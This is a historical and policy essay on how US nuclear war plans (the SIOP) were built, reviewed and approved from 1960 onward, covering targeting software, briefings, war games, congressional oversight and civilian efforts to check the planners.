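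A simulated attack on Russia's nuclear forces used about 1,300 warheads, fewer than in any arms control proposal then under discussion. It destroyed most of Russia's nuclear capability and caused 11 to 17 million civilian casualties, including 8 to 12 million deaths. Many of the warheads exploded at ground level and produced fallout, so the toll varied with the wind and how many people took shelter. In a separate simulation, 150 or 192 warheads aimed at cities caused more than 50 million casualties.

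The simulation could not reveal an error in the real SIOP, because McKinzie and colleagues designed the attacks themselves. They were also arguing for a much smaller arsenal. But they could change an assumption and see the effect on civilians, which a reader of the official damage figures could not do. Damage expectancy measures whether a silo or an airfield is out of action, so it would be the same on two days with different winds, although the number of deaths could differ by millions.

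### From yearly plans to rapid replanning

Strategic Air Command was using many of these concepts before the first SIOP. Its *Atomic Weapons Requirements Study for 1959* (1956) has sections on aimpoints, accuracy, damage criteria and the use of several weapons. The SIOP planners' computer system, later named the Strategic War Planning System, dates from the 1960s.

By 1994 the system ran on an IBM mainframe and had about 20 million lines of code, according to U.S. Strategic Command's *Operational Requirements Documents for USSTRATCOM Strategic War Planning System* (1994). The command expected about 30 planners to use it for targeting, 50 to assign weapons and 50 for analysis, with nine more to review quality. Planners were to decide how to trade one aim against another, and the command did not try to write a formula for a plan's overall quality. Planners and analysts would also use past results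 to judge whether the modernized system's plans were as good as the old ones.

Programmers had designed the system for war with the Soviet Union. *Nuclear Futures* (Kristensen, 1998) cites a March 1992 Strategic Command study, which found that key programs for processing target data could not handle places south of the equator. By then the Soviet Union had collapsed. The number of targets was falling from 10,000 to about 2,000, but planners were adding regional states, and the threat from those states might change within weeks.

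General Lee Butler, then the head of Strategic Command, responded with adaptive planning, which means quickly preparing a new attack option when no existing one fits. Planners would work out responses to generic targets in advance and adjust them when a real threat appeared. The command also introduced a "Living SIOP", a plan that staff would revise continuously instead of rebuilding every year. According to *Strategic War Planning System (SWPS)*, in the fiscal 1998 annual report of the Pentagon's test office (DOT&E), the goal was to cut the time for a full plan from 18 months to six and to produce limited options in as little as 24 hours. Kristensen found that an Air Force laboratory aimed to do some limited replanning in less than 30 minutes.

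Part of the saving came from simpler equipment and fewer people. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the program moved the work from the mainframe to a network of workstations, merged 24 databases into one and was meant to cut staff by 26 percent. A full plan then took 15 months. A single database prevents two offices from working with different figures for the same target, but an error in it can reach every program that uses it. *J5 Warfighting Vision* (Duncan, 1996), a memo from the command's planning directorate, warned of a "high level of risk" while the staff maintained one plan on the old system and built another on the new. If there were delays, the command could not get back the people it had already cut.

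When the Air Force tested the new missile-planning software in July 1997, it mainly measured how long planning took and how many missions failed in the field. The software performed well on both, though DOT&E noted weaknesses in documentation and in reducing errors. These results showed that planners could produce usable missions on time, but not that the hardness estimates behind those missions were right or that the missions followed the president's guidance.

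The system later became the Integrated Strategic Planning and Analysis Network. In 2005 DOT&E found that the requirements document did not adequately define what the modernized system had to do or how to measure its performance. Two years later the main planning software passed its tests, but DOT&E's *Integrated Strategic Planning and Analysis Network (ISPAN)* judged a new tool for planning jointly with other commands neither effective nor suitable for use. According to *Collaboration Enables Strategic Missions*, an article from the military communications association AFCEA, the network can generate several courses of action when a threat arises, with estimates of success and harm to civilians for each, and commanders choose among them.

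The Air Force is now merging this planning software with five other programs, including one for replanning at fixed and mobile command posts during a crisis. The combined system, called the Strategic Mission Planning and Execution System, covers both peacetime and crisis planning. The Air Force requested $75.2 million for it in fiscal 2026, according to HigherGov's *Strategic Mission Planning & Execution System (SMPES)*, a summary of budget documents.

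Faster planning helps a president who might otherwise have to choose between an unsuitable prepared option and none, but it also leaves less time for anyone to question the work. In its 1994 requirements, Strategic Command measured the time for adaptive planning from the arrival of national guidance until the plan was complete but "not necessarily approved". Review and approval would take more time, and a crisis would create pressure to keep both short.

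In 24 hours a reviewer could compare a new option with the president's instructions and look for obvious mistakes, but could not order new missile tests or a fresh study of how well a type of bunker resists blast. Reviewers can check the estimates for weapons in advance. But for a target that analysts have only just found, the location, the hardness and the number of people living nearby would all be new figures, and reviewers would have little time to check them.

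## How the finished plan is reviewed and approved

When the planners in Omaha build a full plan at the normal pace, other officials have time to review it before it takes effect. In 1991 they reviewed it mainly by listening to the planners' own briefings. GAO described one briefing before the plan was complete, another for the chairman's decision, a summary for civilians and, in some years, a briefing for the president.

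### The briefings in 1991

The planners first briefed the Joint Staff and the secretary of defense's policy staff at the end of the application phase, once they had turned weapons and aimpoints into missions. The briefing covered which targets the planners had selected and how they had placed the aimpoints. This was the best time to question a particular target, because the planners could still fix a problem without reopening a finished plan. But they had not finished the damage analysis, so reviewers could not yet see the total damage the strikes would cause.

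The planners presented the finished plan to the Joint Staff and then to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs for approval. The briefing included the damage expectancy and other expected consequences of carrying out the plan. The secretary's policy staff received a summary and checked it against the guidance. If a reviewer raised a significant issue, the policy staff and the Joint Staff resolved it together.

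In GAO's account, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff approved the plan, although by law the chairman commands no forces. GAO did not describe a separate approval by the secretary of defense or the president. A policy official told the auditors that the president received briefings on the plan in 1989 and 1990, but GAO did not report what he saw or whether he asked for changes.

The civilians had the hardest job, because a few people in one office had to judge from a summary whether thousands of strikes followed the guidance. A summary can show that an option leaves out a whole category of targets, such as political leaders, but it is much less likely to show how many of the remaining aimpoints are on the edge of a city.

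Franklin Miller, a Pentagon official who investigated the plan, found that civilian leaders wanted to be able to spare Soviet cities, but the planners had put so many explosions in and around them that this was not feasible. Miller described the episode in a chapter of a general's memoir, according to the Center for Public Integrity, an investigative news organization. He wrote that for decades the military had "thwarted every effort" by civilian officials to understand how the planners chose targets. The distance between the planners in Nebraska and senior civilians in Washington made matters worse, according to the National Security Archive's *US Nuclear Weapons Posture During Cold War* (2020).

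### What had changed by 2012

GAO found that, two decades later, planners were also sending their data to the Joint Staff and the armed services for review. Data are more useful than slides to reviewers, who can search the data and repeat calculations. But the services supply the crews and weapons, so they are probably better at spotting a mission that cannot work than a mission that departs from a president's instructions.

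By then civilians were also approving at least some changes to the guidance or the plan in writing, and the auditors read memoranda of approval from the secretary's office. Officials said the president learned of any significant change. In 2008, for example, the secretary's office directed Strategic Command, the Joint Staff and the policy staff to prepare a briefing for White House officials after a revision of the plan.

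Officials have disclosed little about the procedure since. In November 2024 the Department of Defense told Congress that its senior leaders "routinely" review the prepared plans. It did not name the leaders or say how often they review the plans or what they read.

### A million lines of code in an hour

Lee Butler, the general whose memoir included Miller's chapter, took charge of the planning in Omaha in January 1991. He had earlier headed the Joint Staff's strategic plans and policy directorate, which wrote the chairman's annex and told the planners what to produce. Yet in *General Lee Butler Reflects on Working Toward Peace*, he recalled that he had never had access to the entire plan until he took command.

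Butler later said that military briefers reduced "an almost unfathomable million lines of computer software code" to between 60 and 100 slides, which they presented in about an hour to the few other senior officials with clearance, according to McKinzie and colleagues. That left about 36 seconds to a minute for each slide. The plan had about 12,500 targets when Butler took over, so even 100 slides would have had to cover an average of about 125 targets each.

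The figure for the code is rough. A secretary of defense does not need to read software and could not study every target, so someone has to summarize the plan. Whoever does this decides which facts a reviewer will hear. In Butler's time the planners did it, and they had the least reason to point out weaknesses in their own work.

Lack of space does not explain everything the planners left out. The number of weapons they had aimed at the area around Moscow would have fitted on one line of a slide, but according to the Center for Public Integrity, they disclosed it only after Miller demanded it. Dick Cheney, then secretary of defense, was astonished by the number.

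Sometimes the briefers may not have known the answer either. Butler said in a 1999 speech, *General Lee Butler Addresses the Canadian Network Against Nuclear Weapons*, that different groups were responsible for different sections of the plan. He doubted that anyone had examined every target before he did.

Briefings for presidents, by contrast, explained the plan and how it worked. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961) shows that in September 1961 John F. Kennedy heard about the "salient characteristics" of the first SIOP: the forces, the targets and how it would be carried out. In October 1977 Jimmy Carter joined a simulated missile attack the Joint Chiefs had designed to familiarize him with the plan's procedures, according to the National Security Archive (2024). It was the first such exercise to include a president.

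An outline for Ronald Reagan's briefing covered target priorities, the available options and a possible Soviet attack that could kill 80 million Americans, according to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War*. Presidents need this preparation because they may have only minutes to choose. But a president can learn how to select an option without learning whether the planners built it as the directive required.

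According to Kristensen, Strategic Command's briefing on how it produced the 2003 plan had 123 pages, of which the military declassified 26. A reviewer who has received only an hour of slides can ask for a longer briefing like this one.

### Testing the plan against an imaginary enemy

The damage calculation estimates each American weapon's chance of surviving an enemy attack, but it does not simulate the course of a war, so the military used a war game for that. Each year it prepared a hypothetical Russian plan, the Red Integrated Strategic Offensive Plan (RISOP), and used a computer to simulate a war between that plan and the American one. McKinzie and colleagues report that the game used recent data on forces, population and weather, and that analysts studied the results for weaknesses in the American plan. By April 1999 the enemy side included China, North Korea, Iran, Iraq, Syria and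 Libya as well as Russia.

A game like this can reveal problems that a table of probabilities doesn't show. For example, if the enemy destroys two bomber bases in the first half hour, one attack option might lose a tenth of its weapons while a second loses half. A planner could then spread the second option's weapons among more bases.

McKinzie and colleagues list war-gaming as one of the steps in building the plan, and the command that wrote the plan used the game to predict how well the plan would work. The game's result is therefore limited as evidence that the plan would succeed. Suppose analysts have underestimated how well a Russian command bunker would withstand an explosion, so the damage calculation shows the bunker destroyed. If the game uses the same estimate, the Russian side will lose its commanders and fight badly, and the plan will seem to pass both tests because of the same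 error.

A mistaken belief about the American side can cause the same trouble. Miller wrote that the plan did not allow for waiting until enemy warheads exploded, because senior targeting officers could not believe that a president would choose to wait. In a game with that assumption, American missiles would always leave their silos in time, so nobody would find out how well the plan worked if the president waited.

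Success in the game also doesn't show that the plan has the right aims, because Strategic Command judged the results by the chairman's directives, not the president's. People outside the planning staff could make the test tougher by writing the enemy's plan and choosing the disputed estimates. If the planners objected that the outsiders' numbers were unrealistic, as General Thomas Power did when the Navy simulated the first SIOP in 1961, that would be a reason to run the game with both sets of numbers and see where the results differ.

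Exercises in which officials play themselves can expose dangers that the damage calculation misses, because it has no term for how a third country reacts. In July 2012 James Cartwright, a retired general and former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told senators that land-based American missiles would have to cross Russia to reach a country such as North Korea. Russia might mistake them for an attack on itself and retaliate. He said officials had played out this scenario "I don't know how many times", according to the Center for Public Integrity.

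Congress has since tried to bring more civilians into Strategic Command's yearly deterrence exercises. The U.S. Code's *Participation in United States Strategic Command strategic deterrence exercises* sets rules for those held in fiscal years 2022 through 2032. The Pentagon's policy chief must take part in at least some of each exercise, but the law only "encourages" the president's national security adviser to attend in even-numbered years. The commander has 30 days to report any problems in senior leaders' decision-making. The president must receive a briefing on an exercise and its findings at least once every four years, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §499b*, a summary of the law.

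### What Congress and its auditors can see

Congress pays for the weapons the plan uses, and the plan influences how many the military asks for. In 1990 Senator Dale Bumpers of Arkansas complained to Cheney at a budget hearing that his committee could not choose among weapons programs "without knowing what the SIOP is". He added that many of the people who wrote it never appeared before the senators.

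GAO's two audits did not solve this problem, because the Pentagon withheld the key guidance and the plan both times. In 1991 GAO relied on department manuals, an overview briefing and interviews. It reported that the secretary's office oversaw the targeting process "on a regular basis". That may have been true by then, but it leaves out the long struggle that Miller described. A major Pentagon review of targeting had just ended. Officials told the auditors that it had led to significant changes in the guidance but gave no details, so the auditors did not learn what the Pentagon's reviewers had found wrong with the process.

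In 2012 GAO tried to corroborate the Pentagon's information papers by interviewing officials from the Defense Intelligence Agency and the organizations that had written the papers. Agreement among these officials shows that they described the procedure consistently, but it doesn't show that planners followed it. GAO said it had met its objectives, which is fair because its task was to describe changes in the process.

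According to McKinzie and colleagues, the officials in charge of the plan refused to tell senators at hearings in 2000, in open or closed session, how many civilians an American attack on Russia would kill. McKinzie and colleagues also list deaths among the consequences that planners estimated, so the officials probably had a number.

The law now gives Congress several regular chances to ask about nuclear plans. Under the U.S. Code's *Nuclear Posture* chapter, the defense secretary's yearly briefing must cover plans and options as well as strategy, and the president's advance report on a new strategy must cover any greater reliance on non-nuclear weapons or missile defenses. The U.S. Code also requires six officials, including the Joint Staff's director for strategy, plans and policy and a director from Strategic Command, to brief the armed services committees around May 1 and November 1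 each year. These briefings cover nuclear policy, operations and other topics the committees request. Each official may send a senior civil servant instead, and the requirement ends on January 1, 2028. Congress must also receive an unedited copy of the commander's report on each deterrence exercise, according to PolicyRisk.

None of these provisions requires the Pentagon to hand over the plan. The unclassified report of November 2024 had about five pages of text. It described the president's new instructions in general terms, but did not list the options or give damage figures or an estimate of deaths. A committee could learn more in a classified briefing if its members knew what to ask.

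### How much secrecy the plan needs

The military has good reasons to keep the plan from the public. An enemy who knew which bases the United States would strike, and when, could move forces out of them or concentrate defenses along the attack route. Test results could reveal which American missiles were least reliable. McKinzie and colleagues argued in 2001 that outsiders already knew enough about the weapons and likely targets to approximate the plan, so the government could drop much of the secrecy. But an enemy who guesses that an airfield is a target still doesn't know how many warheads will arrive there or at what minute.

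These reasons are much weaker when the reader is a cleared official whose job is to check the plan. GAO's auditors wrote classified versions of both their reports, so they were already handling secrets. Butler was a general responsible for nuclear policy when he worked in Washington, yet he did not have access to the whole plan. Each additional reader increases the risk of a leak, which is a fair reason to limit the number of readers but not to show each of them only part of the plan. Five people who can read everything are a better check than 50 who each see a summary, and they are probably less likely to leak it.

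Secrecy can also protect planners from embarrassment, and outsiders cannot easily tell when it does. According to the Center for Public Integrity, the Joint Staff removed some details of Miller's disputes with the planners from Butler's memoir before it came out. The removed details may have concerned targets that are still sensitive, mistakes, or both.

### Questions to ask before approving a plan

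A reviewer with an hour cannot check thousands of targets, but can send questions in advance and ask for written answers with the evidence attached. Some planners acting in good faith will still be unable to answer fully, and they should say so before the chairman approves the plan. Miller, for example, never found enough reliable data on fire, radiation and other effects, so he left in place a rule that counted only blast damage. He did get the planners to stop sending NATO aircraft to bomb targets that American missiles would already have destroyed.

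| Question for the planners | The failure behind it |
|---|---|
| Do the dates of the president's, secretary's and chairman's instructions fit together? | In 2012 planners still had a chairman's annex from 2004 and a secretary's guidance from 2008 |
| Who outside the planning staff has compared the full target list with the president's limits? | Civilians checked a summary, and parts of the Cold War plan contradicted presidential guidance |
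| How many weapons would explode in and around each large city? | Planners gave the number for Moscow only after Miller demanded it |
| Has one team examined all the sections together? | Separate groups handled separate sections, and Butler doubted that anyone had studied every target |
| Do other American or allied plans strike the same targets? | NATO aircraft had orders to bomb targets that missiles would already have destroyed |
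| Which effects does the damage figure leave out, and how many people would they kill? | Planners counted only blast damage, and officials refused to give senators an estimate of civilian deaths |
| Does each option still work if the president waits for the first warhead to explode? | Planners assumed that no president would wait |
| Who wrote the enemy's plan for the war game, and who chose the estimates? | Power dismissed the Navy's independent simulation and stopped his own staff's games |
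| Which other countries would detect the missiles, and how might they react? | Missiles bound for North Korea would cross Russia |

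## What reviewers found inside the plan, 1960 to 1991

Between 1960 and 1991, scientists, White House aides, military officers and Pentagon civilians examined the American nuclear war plan from the inside. Many concluded that it would cause far more destruction than its purpose required. Yet its structure stayed much the same for about 25 years, while four administrations tried to change it.

### Why the plan went to Omaha

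By the late 1950s the Air Force, Navy and Army all had nuclear weapons, and commanders in Europe, the Atlantic and the Pacific were making their own plans to use them. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, an analysis in March 1960 found that Strategic Air Command planned to strike about half of the scheduled targets and the other commanders the rest. Often more than one commander wanted the same target. Officers held worldwide conferences to sort out the overlaps, but Admiral Gerry Miller, a Navy planner, recalled that "nothing was really done about it" afterward. His account is in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Gerry Miller* (1986). (He is not the Franklin Miller who later investigated the plan for the Pentagon.)

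President Eisenhower also worried about how much destruction would be enough. In November 1958 a study group described to him a retaliatory attack with one weapon for every Soviet city of more than 25,000 people. He objected that there was "a human limit" to the devastation people could endure (Burr 2004, *The Creation of SIOP-62*) and ordered another study, which recommended an "optimum mix" of military targets and cities. George Kistiakowsky, the White House science adviser, noted in his diary that this would mean killing more than a third of the Soviet population and about 100 million Chinese. The scale troubled Eisenhower, but in February 1960 he approved the study as a basis for planning.

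The services then fought over who should write the plan. The Air Force proposed the head of Strategic Air Command, which had most of the long-range forces and a reputation for powerful computers. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, wanted the Joint Chiefs to keep the job. He warned that they would find it very difficult to review a target list drawn up by another agency. Thomas Gates, the secretary of defense, favored giving the job to Strategic Air Command in Omaha, partly because of its computers.

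On August 11, 1960, Eisenhower listened to Burke for two hours, then sided with Gates. He wanted a single, fully integrated opening attack. The head of Strategic Air Command would direct the new target planning staff, officers from every service would join it, and the Joint Chiefs would write its instructions and approve its work. Burke sent about 40 naval officers, though Strategic Air Command headquarters in Omaha had expected five or six.

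In October a Navy investigation concluded that Strategic Air Command used computers for less than 5 percent of its targeting work. The Navy had just lost the argument and had good reason to understate the computers' role, but its report traced the process step by step and showed how much of the data the staff handled by hand. Burke's warning about review also proved correct. On December 1 Gates, the Chiefs and the senior commanders flew to Omaha for briefings on a plan that would send more than 3,000 weapons at over 1,000 aimpoints. The Chiefs approved it within about a week.

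### Kistiakowsky's visit, 1960

Kistiakowsky had reached Omaha a few weeks before them. He brought George Rathjens from his own staff and Herbert Scoville, who ran the CIA's scientific intelligence office. General Thomas Power, the director of the planning staff, cooperated only because Eisenhower had signed a letter that gave Kistiakowsky about as much authority as the secretary of defense had. The visitors heard briefings and studied the plan.

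Kistiakowsky reported that the damage requirements were probably too high and were creating a false need for more weapons. The planners counted only damage from blast, and he used the destruction of Hiroshima to argue that this was unrealistic. The planners also assigned five weapons to some Soviet military targets even in a retaliatory attack, when the bombers or missiles there might already have left. He thought that if the United States struck first, its forces on constant alert would do so much damage that it might not need to send the rest.

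In Omaha in February 1961, Robert McNamara, the new secretary of defense, asked how many weapons the planners would assign to a city like Hiroshima or Nagasaki. The answer was three, of 80 kilotons each. The requirements thus led planners to assign about 11 times the explosive power of the 22-kiloton bomb that destroyed Nagasaki.

Eisenhower told his naval aide that the findings frightened the devil out of him. But Kistiakowsky had also advised Eisenhower to put the plan into effect, as the best anyone could expect in the circumstances, and the president had less than two months left in office. Gates passed the report to the Joint Chiefs and the planners on January 20, 1961, the day he left the Pentagon. The first SIOP took effect that April without the changes Kistiakowsky had wanted.

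Senior officers were making similar complaints. Burke pointed out that the planners scored a weapon that missed its target as zero, although "misses will kill a lot of Russians and Chinese". Admiral Harry Felt, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, warned that fallout would endanger friendly countries and his own troops.

General David Shoup, the commandant of the Marine Corps, found a direct conflict between the plan and the president's written policy just by comparing the two documents. In 1959 Eisenhower had approved a paper calling for attacks on selected targets in the Soviet Union and, "as necessary", in China and other communist countries. The SIOP put all these countries on one list, whether or not they were in the war. By one account, based on interviews, Shoup asked Power if he could leave China out, and Power replied that he hoped nobody would think of that, because it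 would "really screw up the plan".

*New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (Burr, 2007) reports that Power was unimpressed by these criticisms and decided to continue under the existing guidance. Admiral Miller gave the planners' best defense in 1986. Asked what he would have told Kistiakowsky, he said that anyone who thought the plan was overkill should get the president to change the guidance.

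The planners did not keep strictly to their guidance. The Joint Chiefs required at least a 75 percent chance of delivering the necessary weapons to each target, but the first SIOP averaged 85 percent, which took more weapons. Radiation from that plan and the next would also have exceeded the dosage limits the Joint Chiefs had set to protect people.

### Kennedy's advisers, 1961

McNamara had a background in statistics, and an officer who watched him in Omaha thought his questions about probability were "penetrating". Herbert York, the Pentagon's research director, explained to him that lowering the damage requirement from 90 to 70 percent would halve the force the plan needed, while raising it to 99 percent would double the force. A secretary of defense could therefore change the size of the arsenal by changing this requirement, even if the targets stayed the same.

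Civilians had more trouble finding out what instructions the planners were following. Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst in the Pentagon's international security office in 1961, described in his memoir *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) how the Joint Chiefs had kept their war planning documents from civilian officials. The National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear War Plan Option Sought Destruction of China and Soviet Union* (2018) relies on the memoir for its account of the "deep secrecy" around the Joint Strategic Capabilities Plan. Ellsberg was writing more than 50 years later, but other research on the period also found that civilians with the right clearances had trouble seeing the SIOP.

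Ellsberg helped write new instructions. That spring he drafted a memorandum, which Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy, sent to the Joint Chiefs. They cabled it to the senior commanders in May. McNamara's office wanted the president to be able to spare cities at the start of a war and keep a protected reserve of weapons to threaten them later.

During the Berlin crisis, Carl Kaysen, a Harvard economist who had been at the White House for about a month, examined the existing plan using official papers on its targets, forces and expected damage. His *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961) went to Maxwell Taylor, Kennedy's military adviser, on September 5.

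The plan had 16 options, but Kaysen's analysis showed that they offered no choice of strategy. They differed in how many bombers and missiles would be ready, and all of them drew on the same list of military targets and cities. The alert force alone was expected to kill or injure 37 percent of the Soviet population, and the full force 54 percent. These figures counted only the first 72 hours. Kaysen asked whether Kennedy would order such an attack because Soviet troops had pushed back three Western divisions in Germany.

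Kaysen also worried about what would happen if the United States launched its bombers on a false alarm and then called them back. The bombers might have been flying for six hours and would then need about eight hours on the ground before they could take off again. He feared that leaders might refuse to believe an alarm was false, because admitting it would leave the country weaker in the middle of a crisis.

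The damage figures allowed for bombers that failed or met enemy defenses, but not for American bases that the Soviet Union destroyed first. This was a serious gap because the plan's main purpose was retaliation, and by then the enemy would probably have hit some of those bases. The Joint Chiefs told Kennedy a week later that the plan had no specific factor for such losses, although they had chosen weapons from different kinds of bases to reduce the risk. Even the basic totals were unreliable. One official paper gave the number of bombers and missiles as both 2,258 and 2,338, with no explanation.

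An annex to the memorandum sketched an alternative to the SIOP, a surprise attack on 88 aimpoints. Fifty-five bombers would fly in low, and 41 would reach their first targets. The attack might kill 500,000 to 1 million people in the Soviet Union. But the sketch assumed that Soviet defenses would shoot down no bombers, and the annex called its allowance for other losses "quite arbitrary". If any Soviet weapons survived, even a few megatons on American cities could kill 5 to 13 million people. The annex was evidence that a small group could propose a different plan. It was also a plan for starting a nuclear war, and might have made a president more willing to start one.

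On September 13 the Joint Chiefs briefed Kennedy. Planners had cut a list of more than 80,000 possible targets to 3,729 and grouped them into 1,060 aimpoints, for which they had 3,267 weapons. The president could hold back some strikes, such as those on cities, but the Chiefs warned that this would involve "grave risks". The plan was "designed for execution as a whole", and once he gave the order nobody could quickly rework it.

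They had serious arguments for this. Weapons held back might not survive for later use. About 800 of the aimpoints were military, and many were near cities, so the Soviet Union might not notice that the United States was trying to spare civilians. A long list of options might also confuse commanders after an attack wrecked their communications. But several of these difficulties came from the way the staff had built the plan. For example, it was dangerous to cancel earlier strikes if bombers depended on them to clear their route.

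### Five options and a higher standard, 1962 to 1964

McNamara's demands changed the next plan. The Joint Chiefs issued more detailed guidance that separated targets into nuclear forces, other military forces, and cities and industry. The staff spent eight months turning it into SIOP-63, which took effect in August 1962, about 18 months after McNamara's first visit to Omaha.

The new plan had five main options. Two were preemptive, for use if intelligence showed that a Soviet attack was about to begin, and three were retaliatory. The planners counted as many as 4,000 possible courses of action when they included the various ways of holding back strikes.

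Few of those options were small. The planners assigned about 80 weapons to the Moscow area, and one insider later called the options "five choices for massive retaliation". The planning staff also doubted the idea behind them. Nobody could know whether Soviet leaders would spare American cities in return, and the first explosions might destroy the communications a president would need to control a selective war.

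In October 1963 senior defense officials meeting in Omaha asked for a review of the guidance. The Joint Staff did the review, and Taylor, by then chairman, sent it to the Chiefs in June 1964. These reviewers had far more access than most outsiders. According to the National Security Archive, they could draw on the secret capabilities plan and on a recent study made with the planners in Omaha.

The review endorsed most of what it examined. The guidance called for a 95 percent expectation of damage to the most important nuclear targets, up from 90 percent in the previous plan, and 90 percent for most others. The Joint Staff acknowledged that meeting these figures might not be an economical use of weapons, but it recommended only "more specific instructions". It also found that the president could now leave China out of an attack, as Shoup had wanted in 1961.

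One retaliatory option was meant to destroy the Soviet Union as a "viable" society. Doing the same to China would be harder because 84 percent of its people lived in the countryside. Killing 30 percent of the Chinese population, or 212 million people, would take what the officers called an "exorbitant" effort. They suggested lowering the requirement to destroying 30 cities, killing 30 percent of the urban population and destroying half of the industrial floor space. By their definition, China would then no longer be a viable nation. They also raised the possibility of using deaths, rather than damage to industry, as the main measure of success against an enemy society.

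The reviewers had excellent information, but they used it to work out how to achieve the plan's aims, not to ask whether a president would want to achieve them. McNamara might have asked that question. He later told a biographer that he and the president could have improvised a smaller attack in a crisis, though he admitted that he "never did modify the SIOP to reflect realistic alternatives". Relying on improvisation would have been risky, because the Joint Chiefs had warned Kennedy in 1961 that nobody could rework the plan quickly after an order.

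### Nixon, Kissinger and the Foster panel, 1969 to 1974

Richard Nixon received his first SIOP briefing on January 27, 1969, a week after taking office. It startled him and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, partly because they did not think anyone would believe a threat to carry out the attacks it described. In May, Nixon practiced using the plan aboard an airborne command post. His chief of staff wrote in his diary that Nixon was worried about the "lightly tossed about millions of deaths" (Burr, 2005, *To Have the Only Option That of Killing 80 Million People*).

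Kissinger started asking for smaller options, but the Joint Chiefs replied that the plan was fine and that changing it would weaken it. In March 1970 he flew to Omaha to see it for himself, on behalf of a president who wanted a different plan. The officers who wrote the plan still chose what he could learn about it. General Bruce Holloway, who then directed the planning staff, reported to Washington that the briefings had gone well and that "certain aspects" of the SIOP "were deliberately not gone into".

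A study that Kissinger's committee prepared during 1971 gives the size of the five options then in the plan:

| Option in 1971 | Weapons | Installations |
|---|---|---|
| Preemptive attack on nuclear forces | 3,200 | 1,700 |
| Preemptive attack on nuclear and other military forces | 3,500 | 2,200 |
| Preemptive attack on military forces, cities and industry | 4,200 | 6,500 |
| Retaliation against nuclear and other military forces | 3,200 | 2,100 |
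| Retaliation against military forces, cities and industry | 4,000 | 6,400 |

The smallest options used about three-quarters as many weapons as the largest. A president who wanted to spare cities and industry in a preemptive attack would have held back only 700 of 4,200 weapons. The options differed in what they hit, and a president could also exclude whole countries. But an enemy watching thousands of warheads arrive would probably not have thought any of these attacks limited.

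The same study found that the plan would probably fail at one of its main aims. American forces could damage 70 percent of the industry that supported the Soviet and Chinese war effort, but they could not destroy a significant part of the Soviet Union's nuclear forces. They could therefore do little to limit the damage to the United States. This conclusion drew on an analysis by the Joint Chiefs themselves, which Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird had ordered in August 1970 and received eight months later.

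In early 1972 Laird asked John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, to lead a panel on the war plan. By May the panel had proposed three sizes of attack: major options much like the existing ones, smaller "selective" options, and "limited" options that might stop a war early. If a war could not be stopped, the panel wanted American forces to concentrate on preventing the enemy's recovery. Philip Odeen of Kissinger's staff saw a chance to regain control of an issue that "for too long has been out of the President's control".

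Some officials doubted that limited attacks would stay limited. General John Meyer, then head of Strategic Air Command, did not expect the Soviet Union to see an attack of more than a few missiles as limited, particularly in a crisis. CIA director William Colby thought a limited attack might escalate through misunderstanding. State Department planners warned Kissinger that limited options could make leaders too confident about using nuclear weapons. An earlier Pentagon study had concluded that American command centers were unlikely to survive and function well enough to run such a war.

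Kissinger answered that a president with no small options might be paralyzed in a crisis. Neither side could prove its case, since nobody had ever fought a limited nuclear war. But the disagreement was about whether such options were wise, and the president had the authority to decide that. On January 17, 1974, Nixon settled it by signing a directive that called for a wide range of limited options.

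In April James Schlesinger, by then secretary of defense, issued the detailed guidance, which required major, selected, regional and limited options. The major options still had to do moderate damage to about 70 percent of the industry supporting the enemy's war effort. Planners could use damage requirements of 90 percent or more, and they still ignored fire damage. The guidance described the limited options only in general terms, perhaps because officials found it hard to think of realistic ones.

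The resulting plan, SIOP-5, took effect in early 1976, seven years after Nixon's briefing and about 18 months after he resigned. According to Burr, it contained no limited strikes.

Admiral Miller returned to Omaha in 1973 as the planning staff's deputy director. He recalled that when he asked to see the guidance, an aide brought him the same sheet of paper he had filed in 1960, with his own notes in the margin. The Joint Chiefs had issued new guidance since then, so this sheet can hardly have been the only instruction in force, but his account suggests how little some planners thought had changed. He also remembered that the target list "really jumped" after Schlesinger issued his guidance, though Schlesinger had probably expected the list to shrink. Miller advised changing the guidance, which was necessary, but someone also had to check how the planners applied it.

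### Carter's directive and what happened to it

Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, discovered in 1977 that the military had prepared only a few limited options and that the retaliatory options were still massive. Carter ordered a series of studies that took about three years. Brzezinski's aide William Odom wanted to replace most of the prepared options with a staff that could design attacks during a war, as events required. Carter's advisers settled on a mixture of the two.

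Presidential Directive 59, which Carter signed in July 1980, called for prepared options against a broad range of targets and the ability to plan new ones at short notice. A first response was to be aimed mainly at military forces and the systems that controlled them. The directive also required planners to limit damage to cities and to let the president withhold attacks on some targets. Harold Brown, the secretary of defense, issued more detailed guidance a few months later.

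Carter and Brown did not know that the commanders were following this guidance "loosely at best", as Burr puts it. The same happened with Ronald Reagan's 1981 directive. Nobody in Washington had the job of comparing the finished plan with the directive in enough detail to notice.

Franklin Miller began to see the inconsistencies in the early 1980s as a strategic policy official in the Pentagon, but he was not in a position to act on them for several years. By the fall of 1986 he had a small group of analysts and, more importantly, access to targeting data that civilians had not seen before. The data showed that the planners had created no limited options and no true way to spare cities. With the support of Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger, the group wrote guidance for both, about six years after Carter signed his directive and more than 12 years after Nixon signed his.

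### The cuts of 1989 to 1991

The largest review came as the Cold War ended. It took two years, and a small team of senior Pentagon civilians finished it in 1991 with little help from the White House or other agencies. The Joint Chiefs endorsed the result and sent it to Dick Cheney, the secretary of defense. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Scratches Nuclear Targets in Soviet Bloc*, the plan then had about 8,500 targets in the Soviet bloc and about 12,000 weapons to strike them in an all-out war. The review removed well over 1,000 of those targets and perhaps more than 2,000. (Other accounts give about 12,500 targets for the plan at this time, probably because they count differently.)

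About 1,000 of the canceled targets were in Eastern Europe, including Soviet bases, Bulgarian steel mills and Czechoslovak tank factories. Soviet troops were leaving the region and its governments were no longer enemies, so almost any reviewer would have removed these targets. The cuts inside the Soviet Union, which included reserve airstrips and empty command posts, are better evidence of the quality of the earlier planning. One former Pentagon official complained that the planners seemed to have targeted "almost every telephone pole".

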